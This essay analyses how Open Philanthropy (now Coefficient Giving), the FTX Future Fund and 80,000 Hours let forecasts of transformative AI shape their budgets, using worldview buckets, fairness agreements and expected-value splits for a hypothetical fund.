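1. Every January, Anna, Ben and Carla give the probability that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2031, using the definition they agreed at the start. The fund averages their answers.
2. If the average is within ten percentage points of the figure behind the current budget, the split stays the same.
3. If it has moved further, the fund recalculates the expected-value split and moves halfway to it, using only money that it hasn't already promised to grantees.
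4. If an AI system passes the research test, or if none has passed by the end of 2027, the fund holds a review within a month. It updates its credence using the 90% and 30% that it wrote down beforehand, then applies the third rule.

A pass would raise fast work's share from 57% to 69%, and a fail would lower it to 37%. Without the deadline in the fourth rule, the test could only move money towards fast work, because the lack of a pass would never count as a fail.

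The forecasters also have to avoid counting the test twice. If Anna has already raised her probability because of a pass in November, the fund shouldn't multiply her odds by three again in January. The fund should compare each new average with the figure behind its current budget, not with last January's answer, so that the ten-point margin doesn't hide a slow drift. Four yearly rises of three points would then change the budget in the fourth year, even though no single rise was large enough to do so.

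## How Open Philanthropy's buckets have handled AI timelines

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding work on AI risk in 2015, and by the end of 2016 it was deliberately spreading its money across worldviews. None of those worldviews depended on a date for transformative AI, but forecasts of that date still affected the budget. One prominent critic says the organisation trusted a forecast that put the date much too late.

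### From informal standards to buckets

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no fixed budget shares. Karnofsky wrote that staff funded each cause until returns fell sharply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. They roughly compared grants with giving cash directly to poor people. They looked for "very strong" opportunities in most causes but accepted "reasonably strong" ones in causes that were especially promising or neglected. Karnofsky called this far from ideal, but the organisation could fund everything that met these standards, so it didn't yet have to ration money between worldviews.

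By 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to give away much more, and Karnofsky set out a more formal plan with three main worldviews:

- The *long-termist* worldview judges grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects.
- The *near-termist, human-centric* worldview judges them by how much they help people over a shorter period.
- The *near-termist, animal-inclusive* worldview covers the same period but gives animals substantial moral weight.

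Karnofsky thought long-term causes would probably get at least half of the available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which helps people in ways that don't depend on exotic arguments. He also wanted at least $50 million a year for policy work and another $50 million for scientific research, partly to build expertise that any worldview could use. He left the other shares open but expected a significant one to go to farm animals.

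The 10% was a minimum that would show a serious commitment to helping the poor and guard against self-deception. In practice, the money followed GiveWell's recommendations. Half of it had to be spent at a rate of 5% of each year's giving, and GiveWell could decide how quickly to spend the other half. Open Philanthropy offered it a range of speeds, from using up that half in five years to making it last more than fifty, and GiveWell chose one near the fast end. After subtracting other commitments to GiveWell and checking that the change from the previous year wasn't too large, Open Philanthropy settled on $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

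Credence was only a starting point for setting the larger shares. Karnofsky imagined having 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another whose best grants would do 1,000 times as much good if that worldview were right. Dividing the money by credence would give the second worldview a fifth of it, while comparing grants on a common metric would give it nearly everything. Open Philanthropy expected to end up between these two results. Staff would write down the shares they preferred and compare their reasons, but Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple whose foundation, Good Ventures, supplied most of the money, would make the final decision.

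### Fairness agreements

Karnofsky also wanted more money to go to worldviews that found unusually good opportunities. His justification began with a thought experiment in the 2016 essay, in which people with different values negotiate before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money should put some of it into everyone else's favourite causes, up to the point where returns diminish. He guessed that ten times the money does only about twice as much good, so the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while the others would gain far more.

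In 2018 he extended this to what he called a *fairness agreement*, a deal that worldviews would have made before knowing which of them would find the best giving opportunities, and which the funder keeps to afterwards. Suppose the example fund also supported global health, and began with $50 million each for health and existential risks. Before anyone has studied the risks, both worldviews think work on them is equally likely to do three units of good per million dollars or one. Health work always does one unit per million dollars by its own standards. The worldviews agree that existential risks will get $60 million if the opportunities turn out to be good and $30 million if they are poor.

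| Expected good, by each worldview's own standards | $50 million each | Fairness agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risks | 100 units | 105 units |
| Global health | 50 units | 55 units |

Both sides expect to do better under the deal, so a funder can argue that both would have accepted it. If research then suggests that the opportunities are good, perhaps because AI may arrive soon, the fund moves $10 million from health to existential risks.

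The numbers depend on what supporters of each worldview would have expected beforehand, which is hard to establish when nobody negotiated. Ajeya Cotra, who researched the division of the budget for Open Philanthropy, discussed this problem in 2021. If the biggest existential risk had turned out to be an asteroid with a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone, she thought it would be unfair for the long-term worldview to keep a third of the money. But she couldn't say whether there was more suffering on factory farms than people should have expected at the start of the Industrial Revolution. She preferred to use what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had expected in about 2010. Wiblin, her interviewer, objected that this seemed arbitrary.

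Cotra suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money through fairness agreements, and the rest partly by credence and partly by how much was at stake. She also suggested agreeing in advance that the long-term worldview would get more if AI risk turned out to be larger or easier to reduce than staff then believed.

### How timelines entered the budget

The example fund's original $100 million would all belong in the long-term bucket, because fast work and slow work both reduce existential risks. Within that bucket, Open Philanthropy treated AI timelines as an ordinary factual question. Cotra said that AI was probably a bigger problem than pandemics, but that the last dollar spent on AI would probably do less good than it could in biosecurity, so the bucket should fund both. This is expected-value reasoning with diminishing returns. A shorter timeline could change the balance between AI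 and biosecurity without any negotiation between worldviews.

Timelines also affected how much the long-term bucket received. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated about a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which Cotra said was an important part of the case for giving AI risk extra attention from senior staff. In the 2018 plan, Karnofsky argued that if Open Philanthropy was right about transformative AI, this was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future. He thought the long-term worldview would therefore do well under many kinds of fairness agreement.

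The line between the buckets was not sharp. One version of near-termism in the 2018 plan counted any good that people could in principle observe within about 50 years. An AI catastrophe in 2032 would fall well within that period and kill people alive today. Karnofsky accepted that near-termist values alone might justify some work on catastrophic risks. But Cotra thought the near-termist staff differed from their colleagues in method as well as values, preferring causes with measurable results and distrusting long philosophical arguments for a single priority. Short timelines might persuade some of them to fund AI safety, but others would still want better evidence that the grants worked.

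Cotra began researching AI timelines to help answer a budget question. In 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy was deciding which worldviews and causes should get most of its planned growth, and she considered AI timelines the most urgent factual question that could affect the decision. At first she meant to check the arguments of the organisation's technical advisers, but the work grew into a major report, whose median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Because these are different milestones, the gap between the dates overstates how much she changed her mind. By 2024 she was leading Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety.

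### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people with short timelines had recently made much better predictions than he had. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and it hadn't. But the organisation did not attribute all its changes to this.

| Change | Main reason given | Were timelines a stated reason? |
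|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025 | Better AI had made safety experiments more useful, and researchers now lacked money and talent more than ideas | Not directly |
| A senior staff member began leading preparations for early AI | The organisation wanted to respond faster if AI arrived soon | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 | It was working with more donors | No |
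| The 2026 allocation to GiveWell rose from $175 million to $1 billion in July 2026 | It expected more philanthropic money in future | Yes, as a secondary reason |
| Work on AI and biosecurity expanded urgently | Transformative AI may arrive soon | Yes |

Berger wrote that the technical safety team had responded to the urgency of the moment, which may partly refer to timelines. Total giving grew by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and technical AI safety's share of it roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%. Those shares exclude grants for AI policy and other AI work.

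Within AI, Coefficient Giving spreads its money over projects that seem useful in many possible futures. Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff could spend their time helping start organisations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028. He would choose this longer-term growth over a rise in 2026 if he had to. That makes sense if the crucial decisions about AI are several years away, but if they come in 2027, quick grants to existing groups might have done more good.

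In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said the new name was meant to mark a new chapter as an organisation that explicitly serves many donors. She also said that years of accelerating progress had made the urgency of AI risk feel real to her, but she didn't connect this with the name. Coefficient Giving kept the idea of worldview diversification. In his letter, Berger mentions that the organisation still has to make some budget decisions in which one worldview's gain is another's loss.

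In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving cites timelines much more directly as a reason. It says that transformative AI may arrive soon, that the world isn't ready, and that it has spent the past year and a half learning to act faster. Coefficient Giving expects at least some biosecurity work to matter if AI arrives early, whereas the example fund treats pandemic work as useful only if AI arrives late.

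### Why timelines affected spending on global health

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving said its giving would grow in 2026 because Good Ventures' assets had risen by about 50% in two years and other donors were more interested. It allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised that sum nearly sixfold, mainly because Coefficient Giving now expected much more money for global health in the coming years. It wanted to fund good projects before new donors made them scarcer, and to help charities grow enough to use the new money. It warned that the expected money depended on very volatile assets and might never arrive.

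AI progress was a secondary reason. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that fewer people need help from global health charities, so a donor with a fixed amount for global health should spend it sooner. Suppose the donor can buy malaria nets now or invest the money until 2032, and early AI would make the nets unnecessary. At the example fund's 40% credence in early arrival, there is a 60% chance that anyone will still need the nets, so the investment would have to grow by 67%, or about 11% a year for five years, to make waiting worthwhile. At a 20% credence, it would have to grow by 25%, or a little under 5% a year.

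Timelines therefore changed when the global health bucket would spend its money, which is different from changing its share. Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the global health and wellbeing work, had different timelines, but they could still agree to spend faster because any substantial chance of early AI is a reason to do so. A third reason for spending faster was that Good Ventures had long wanted to give its money away sooner.

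So much went to GiveWell because of a separate calculation. Coefficient Giving had halved its minimum standard for global health grants and estimated that the new standard was equivalent to 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell's minimum was 6, so the last dollar did more good at GiveWell. This shared scale compares only grants within one part of the budget. Berger also saw GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modest form of worldview diversification. Reid thought the comparison of minimum standards already accounted for that benefit.

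*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. The $1 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations could therefore make up about half of the year's giving, compared with the 10% that Karnofsky had planned for straightforward charity. Coefficient Giving may still be following his plan for long-term causes, because his shares applied to all the money it would ever give, and it described the $1 billion as a one-off surge. The commitment is more than double the $418 million in grants that GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports for all of 2025.

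In his September interview with Smith, Berger said the early AI grants looked good in hindsight. The organisation had made them because it saw a low probability of an enormous outcome. He didn't give timelines as a reason for the size of any area's budget. When Smith asked why Coefficient Giving didn't spend more on American democracy, Berger replied that the problem was less neglected than others.

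### The dispute over the old forecasts

In December 2025, Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had let bad forecasts determine its funding. He cited Cotra's median date and a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that these reports represented the organisation's view, and that his research institute, MIRI, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those beliefs. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Evidence that Open Philanthropy had merely tolerated their opinions wouldn't change his mind.

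In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter who seemed to have inside knowledge of the grant-making said that many staff had median timelines of less than 30 years and thought the risk was above 10%. The commenter added that many put extra effort into early, dangerous scenarios because they believed these were easier to influence, and had the impression that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios. Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy had deliberately acted on the hypothesis that powerful AI would arrive within 20 years.

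Those accounts are compatible with a late median, because high leverage can outweigh a low probability. With logarithmic returns, the example fund would still split its budget evenly if it put early arrival at only 10% and fast work had nine times the leverage of slow work. A funder's median date is therefore a poor guide to where its money goes. Yudkowsky could also be right about what staff told MIRI, since Open Philanthropy could have aimed much of its money at early scenarios and still judged some applicants by the two reports.

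Other replies defended the forecast itself. One commenter still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for transformative AI as Cotra had defined it, which was software that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20–30% a year. Another compared her predictions with those of superforecasters. She predicted in her 2020 report that someone would spend $1 billion on training a single AI system in 2025. Superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest training run to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. If her date was too late, a funder who had relied on those superforecasters would probably have made a worse mistake.

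In the discussion on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had expected AI within 10 to 20 years. Yudkowsky replied to one of its defenders that the staff had been earnest but had ended up with absurd beliefs that suited their funders and friends. Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the organisation had no single institutional view of AI risk. If so, outsiders may have been wrong to read any one report as its position, although Yudkowsky would still ask whose view decided the grants.

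The two sides also disagreed about the AI Worldviews Contest, which Open Philanthropy ran in 2023 to find essays that might change its mind. One critic said that all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk, and saw this as a sign that the organisation welcomed only comfortable criticism. Even if this is accurate, the prizes show which essays impressed the judges and are weak evidence about the grants.

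### Whether the buckets cushioned the mistake

Cotra's 2020 forecast hasn't been proved wrong, because nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive. But she and Berger both now expect it sooner than they did. The table shows what would have followed if the forecast was too late and the example fund had put early arrival at 10% when the right figure was 40%. It assumes logarithmic returns and twice as much leverage for fast work.

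| How the fund divides $100 million | Fast/slow split | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with the right credence | 57/43 | None |
| Expected value with the mistaken credence | 18/82 | $31 million |
| Timeline buckets sized by the mistaken credence | 10/90 | $49 million |

Timeline buckets would have made the mistake worse, because they would have repeated the bad forecast and also ignored leverage. Open Philanthropy instead divided its buckets by worldview. If the example fund had put half its money into global health, only the other $50 million would have depended on the forecast, and the waste would have fallen to about $16 million. Any spending on another cause would have had the same effect, though, and it wouldn't have improved decisions inside the long-term bucket.

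Separate teams may also have protected funding for AI safety. Berger says he was glad his colleagues worked on AI but at first doubted that it was as important or tractable as they thought. Tuna says her heart was in global health for most of her time in philanthropy. If people with their views had ranked every grant on one list, AI safety might have received much less. Instead, specialists who took the risk seriously had money to spend. In 2019 they gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 fellows in each. A grant like that is useful whether AI arrives in 2032 or 2050, and missing it would have been hard to make up for later.

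The comparison changes if the alternative is a common metric that counts future people. Karnofsky expected that using such a metric would put almost all the money into long-term causes. Compared with that, the buckets reduced spending on AI. Whether they raised or lowered spending on AI safety therefore depends on who would otherwise have done the calculation, and with what values.

There is little evidence that buckets slowed the correction. Technical AI safety giving more than tripled in one year, and Berger attributed the earlier limits to a lack of talent, research ideas and staff time, without mentioning a cap on the long-term bucket. Some delays came from the research process. According to people who worked on it, Tom Davidson had a model of very rapid AI progress running at Open Philanthropy by December 2021, but he spent another year improving and reviewing it, and published it two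 months after ChatGPT's release. Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith all left in 2025. Berger called rebuilding an AI research team a potential priority for 2026, so for a time the organisation may have had fewer people to point out errors in its forecasts.

Growing budgets make the effect of the buckets hard to see. Nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced further increases outside AI. Shorter timelines could therefore bring more money to AI safety without cutting any other worldview's budget. Flat total giving would be a harder test of the 2018 plan to move gradually between budgets, because one worldview's budget could then grow only if another's shrank.

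Coefficient Giving's letter, its July announcement and Berger's interview don't reveal what share of each year's money went to each worldview, what credences the leaders used, or whether they ever applied a fairness agreement. Forecasts may also have been kept private. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked the audience not to say so. They feared that publicity would draw others into building AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. Published reports from those years may therefore give later dates for advanced AI than the people advising on grants expected.

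Old grants could settle part of the argument if staff had written down, at the time, when they expected transformative AI and how much each grant would achieve if AI came earlier or later. Coefficient Giving could start recording those estimates now by adding a few lines to each grant write-up.

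## Organisations that let one timeline view steer the whole budget

Open Philanthropy used separate buckets to reserve some money for global health and farm animals, whatever its staff believed about AI. Two other organisations came closer to letting a single view of AI decide how they used their resources. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its probability estimates about AI. In 2025 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, decided to focus most of its new work on advanced AI.

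Neither published an expected-value calculation. We can still ask both of them what such a calculation would need to include:

1. Did the organisation state its credence in early arrival as a number?
2. Did it estimate leverage separately from probability?
3. Did it allow for diminishing returns?
4. Did it have a plan for late arrival and a date for reviewing the decision?
5. Did it count on others to cover the risks it left out, and had they agreed to?

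### The Future Fund's prize

In *Announcing the Future Fund’s AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead published three credences and offered $500,000 for any new analysis that moved one of them far enough.

| Claim | Credence | Change that would earn $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, people lose control of it and humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% |

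Moving the first or third figure below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. Beckstead used "AGI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as software that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, which is roughly transformative AI. The credences were his own and not necessarily his colleagues'. He said he would be willing to bet at those odds, but that they were not based on a detailed model.

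The fund said better answers would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In its announcement, it admitted that its interest in AI might be "a misguided sideshow", or that it might need to focus on AI even more or be working on the wrong parts of the problem. It strongly suspected that at least one of these was true. But it didn't say which grants it would increase or cut at which credence.

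Suppose the example fund's early case ran until 2043 instead of 2031. With logarithmic returns and twice the leverage for fast work, that work would get 33% of the budget at a 20% credence, and 18% or 62% at the two prize thresholds. If the right credence were 45% and the fund kept its 33/67 split, it would waste about $16 million of its $100 million. Paying $500,000 for a convincing correction therefore looks cheap, though less so if a bad argument convinced the judges.

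The fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters review some of the entries as a check on its own judgment. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, that entrant could still receive $200,000.

One commenter on the announcement objected that, with thresholds, two essays that each moved a credence halfway might earn nothing, and an entrant with evidence on both sides would have a reason to publish only one side. The commenter wanted the fund to pay for every shift in proportion to its size. Another replied that moving a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much as moving the whole way, because a small shift changes few decisions and improves each one only slightly. The example fund's waste from an out-of-date credence also grew roughly with the square of the error.

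A more serious complaint was that the contest left out tractability, meaning how much anyone can reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 15% and a grant would remove a thousandth of it. An essay then persuades the fund that the risk is 35%, for reasons that also make it much harder to reduce, so the same grant would remove only one three-thousandth. The grant would now lower the risk by 0.012 percentage points instead of 0.015. The essay would win $500,000, and a fund that looked only at the probability would spend more on AI when it should probably spend less. The commenter noted that the contest also seemed to exclude arguments that another existential risk was more pressing.

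FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about six weeks before the contest was due to close, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid and suggested that entrants try Open Philanthropy's contest instead. Open Philanthropy stressed that its contest was new, with different judges and less prize money. Several researchers had already published essays for the Future Fund's prize. AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists one by Katja Grace on the weaknesses of the basic argument for AI risk. The fund doesn't appear to have judged any of them, so nobody found out whether an essay could have changed how it spent its money.

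### Why 80,000 Hours chose to focus on AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, while also publishing research on many other careers. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Niel Bowerman and 80,000 Hours, March 2025) gave two main reasons for concentrating on AI. The organisation thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought people could still influence how AGI turned out, because governments hadn't yet settled the laws and norms around it.

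The evidence for the date included a Metaculus forecast, research on the limits to scaling AI, and the opinions of people inside AI companies. A commenter objected that an AI could meet Metaculus's definition by passing a few tests and assembling a model car, even if it couldn't replace an office worker. Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the Metaculus question was a mediocre proxy. Internally, 80,000 Hours mainly used AGI to mean AI that matches at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is probably easier to reach than transformative AI.

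The announcement gave no probability for 2030. After January 2026, the charity changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" on its own site. A footnote to 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) now says that AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and that neither period has a probability above 50%. That is consistent with a 10% chance by 2030 and a 15% chance between 2030 and 2035, but also with 40% and 45%. If the example fund's early case ended in 2030 and returns were constant, the fund would put its whole budget into slow work under the first pair of probabilities and into fast work under the second.

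80,000 Hours (2026) treats leverage as a separate question but doesn't estimate it. On its strategy page, it argues that only a few thousand people work on the problem, and that they can make progress now because institutions for governing AI are still forming. It also says that AI will likely be able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks by 2040, and potentially much sooner. In a footnote, it explains that this date is deliberately conservative, to keep the page from going out of date, and isn't its current forecast.

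### What it cut and what it kept

In April 2025 Bowerman described what the change would mean for each programme.

| Programme | What 80,000 Hours planned to reduce | What it planned to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Website | New articles that don't help AI go well | Existing articles and the general career guide |
| Podcast | Episodes on other subjects, from about 60% to about 20% | Occasional episodes on other subjects |
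| Job board | Staff time spent choosing jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare | Some of those jobs, chosen with more automation |
| Advising | Calls with people not mainly interested in AI | Advice on all its top problems, with a higher bar for acceptance |

These decisions took account of what each activity displaced, which is the right thing to compare when returns diminish. Bowerman and 80,000 Hours pointed out that adding a non-AI job to the board hardly affected the search for AI jobs, whereas a writer working on a non-AI article couldn't also write about AI. The charity also said it didn't yet have enough staff to cover AI safety well. It kept biosecurity work where AI increased the danger.

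### Objections and replies

Some critics agreed that AI was the most important problem but still opposed the decision. One who worked on AI full-time argued in the discussion of the announcement that putting existential risk first may depend on disputed moral views, and that central organisations in effective altruism should give the alternatives some weight. Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, replied that the risks from AI are high enough to come first without any extreme moral view, although one might have to care somewhat about future people. The critic's objection would support a separate bucket for different values, but not one for the late arrival of advanced AI.

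Another commenter wanted the charity to launch its AI work under a new name and keep a smaller version of the old service. The commenter argued that if transformative AI was only five years away, nuclear and biosecurity specialists needed to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed in short timelines. Staff agreed that this work was important. They had considered a separate website, but Koehler said it would take a lot of time and the change was urgent. Staff also thought that the existing site didn't convey how urgent they believed AI to be.

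The new focus could even reduce the number of people who work on AI. A volunteer who managed the French translation of the career guide said he found effective altruism through the site's general advice and would have skipped a site about AI. He later gave the largest share of his donations to AI. An organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending students to 80,000 Hours for advice. One staff member accepted that fewer people would discover effective altruism, but thought the change was worth it overall.

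Others worried that the charity's reputation would suffer if AI progress stalled. Koehler replied that slow progress would probably be worse for the charity's impact but better for the world, and that she would still feel good about having expressed an uncertain view honestly. A commenter added that the charity could gain a lot of credibility if it turned out to be right.

80,000 Hours said it would identify signs that the plan was going wrong and revisit its priorities after 2025. A commenter asked when it would choose those signs, whether it would publish them, and how likely it thought it was that the decision was a mistake. Nobody replied in the discussion. Another commenter, untanglerfish, suggested that 80,000 Hours publicly promise to return to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a set amount, or if AI failed a chosen test by 2030. The example fund's review rules include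 a similar trigger.

### How the decision has worked out

80,000 Hours (2025) reported in September that the change had "gone well internally". Staff seemed more energetic, and a video about the *AI 2027* scenario had received 5.1 million views. But the charity warned that it had written the review more positively than usual, partly because problems are harder to describe briefly.

80,000 Hours reported mixed results in its next report, the *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025. The charity had grown to 50 staff, and the typical employer still rated its job board 8 out of 10, but employers were getting more weak applicants from the board than in 2024. Clicks on job advertisements missed their target because the team was busy with another project, and website visits fell mainly because the charity did less marketing.

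These results don't show whether the bet was right, which would require estimating how many people moved into useful AI jobs because of the change and how much good the charity would have done with its old strategy. In September 2026, the *Half-year update* was still the newest entry on 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* page.

80,000 Hours kept its focus through the forecast swings that Wiblin described, and in May 2026 it was still trying to grow. This may be reasonable, since AI had been its top problem long before it thought AGI was plausible by 2030, and much of its advice would be similar if the date were 2035. But it has published no threshold for changing course, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered the later forecasts and found them unimportant or carried on without considering them.

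### What a bucket would have protected

| Question | Future Fund | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Credence stated? | Yes, with thresholds for large changes | No, only "plausible" and later a rough ordering of periods |
| Leverage estimated separately? | Only the size of the danger | Argued for, without figures |
| Diminishing returns? | Not discussed with the prize | Partly, by comparing what each activity displaced |
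| Plan for late arrival? | None given with the prize | Old material stays online, with no set conditions for a return |
| Date for review? | Contest due to close in December 2022 | "After 2025", with no published warning signs |
| Others expected to cover the rest? | Not discussed with the prize | Yes, but without firm commitments |

80,000 Hours named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as alternatives for people interested in other causes, and suggested someone could start a service for nuclear and biosecurity careers. When a commenter proposed that the Centre for Effective Altruism fill the gap, its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, said he wanted such resources to exist but that his organisation wasn't the right place for them at the time. A funder that relies on other funders to cover the areas it drops should check whether they will before it cuts anything.

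Fixed buckets would have stopped the Future Fund from moving hundreds of millions of dollars in response to one persuasive but mistaken essay. They would also have stopped it from doing so in response to a correct one, at a cost of about $16 million for every $100 million in the earlier example. They wouldn't have helped when FTX collapsed, because every bucket would have depended on the same source of money.

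With a separate bucket, 80,000 Hours could have kept its advice on other careers up to date and retained staff who knew those fields, but it might have produced less work on AI. For example, its podcast released 38 main episodes in 2024. At that rate, keeping AI at 40% of episodes instead of raising it to 80% would mean about 15 fewer AI episodes a year.

A smaller reserve might have been enough. Having 5% of the staff keep the other advice current for five years would take the equivalent of three months' work by the whole organisation. If returning to a broad focus without that reserve would take a full year's work, the reserve would be worth having once the chance of returning was above 25%, or at a lower chance if the advice also helped readers in the meantime. The chance of returning could be much smaller than the chance that AGI arrives after 2030, because 80,000 Hours might still consider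 AI the most pressing problem in 2031.
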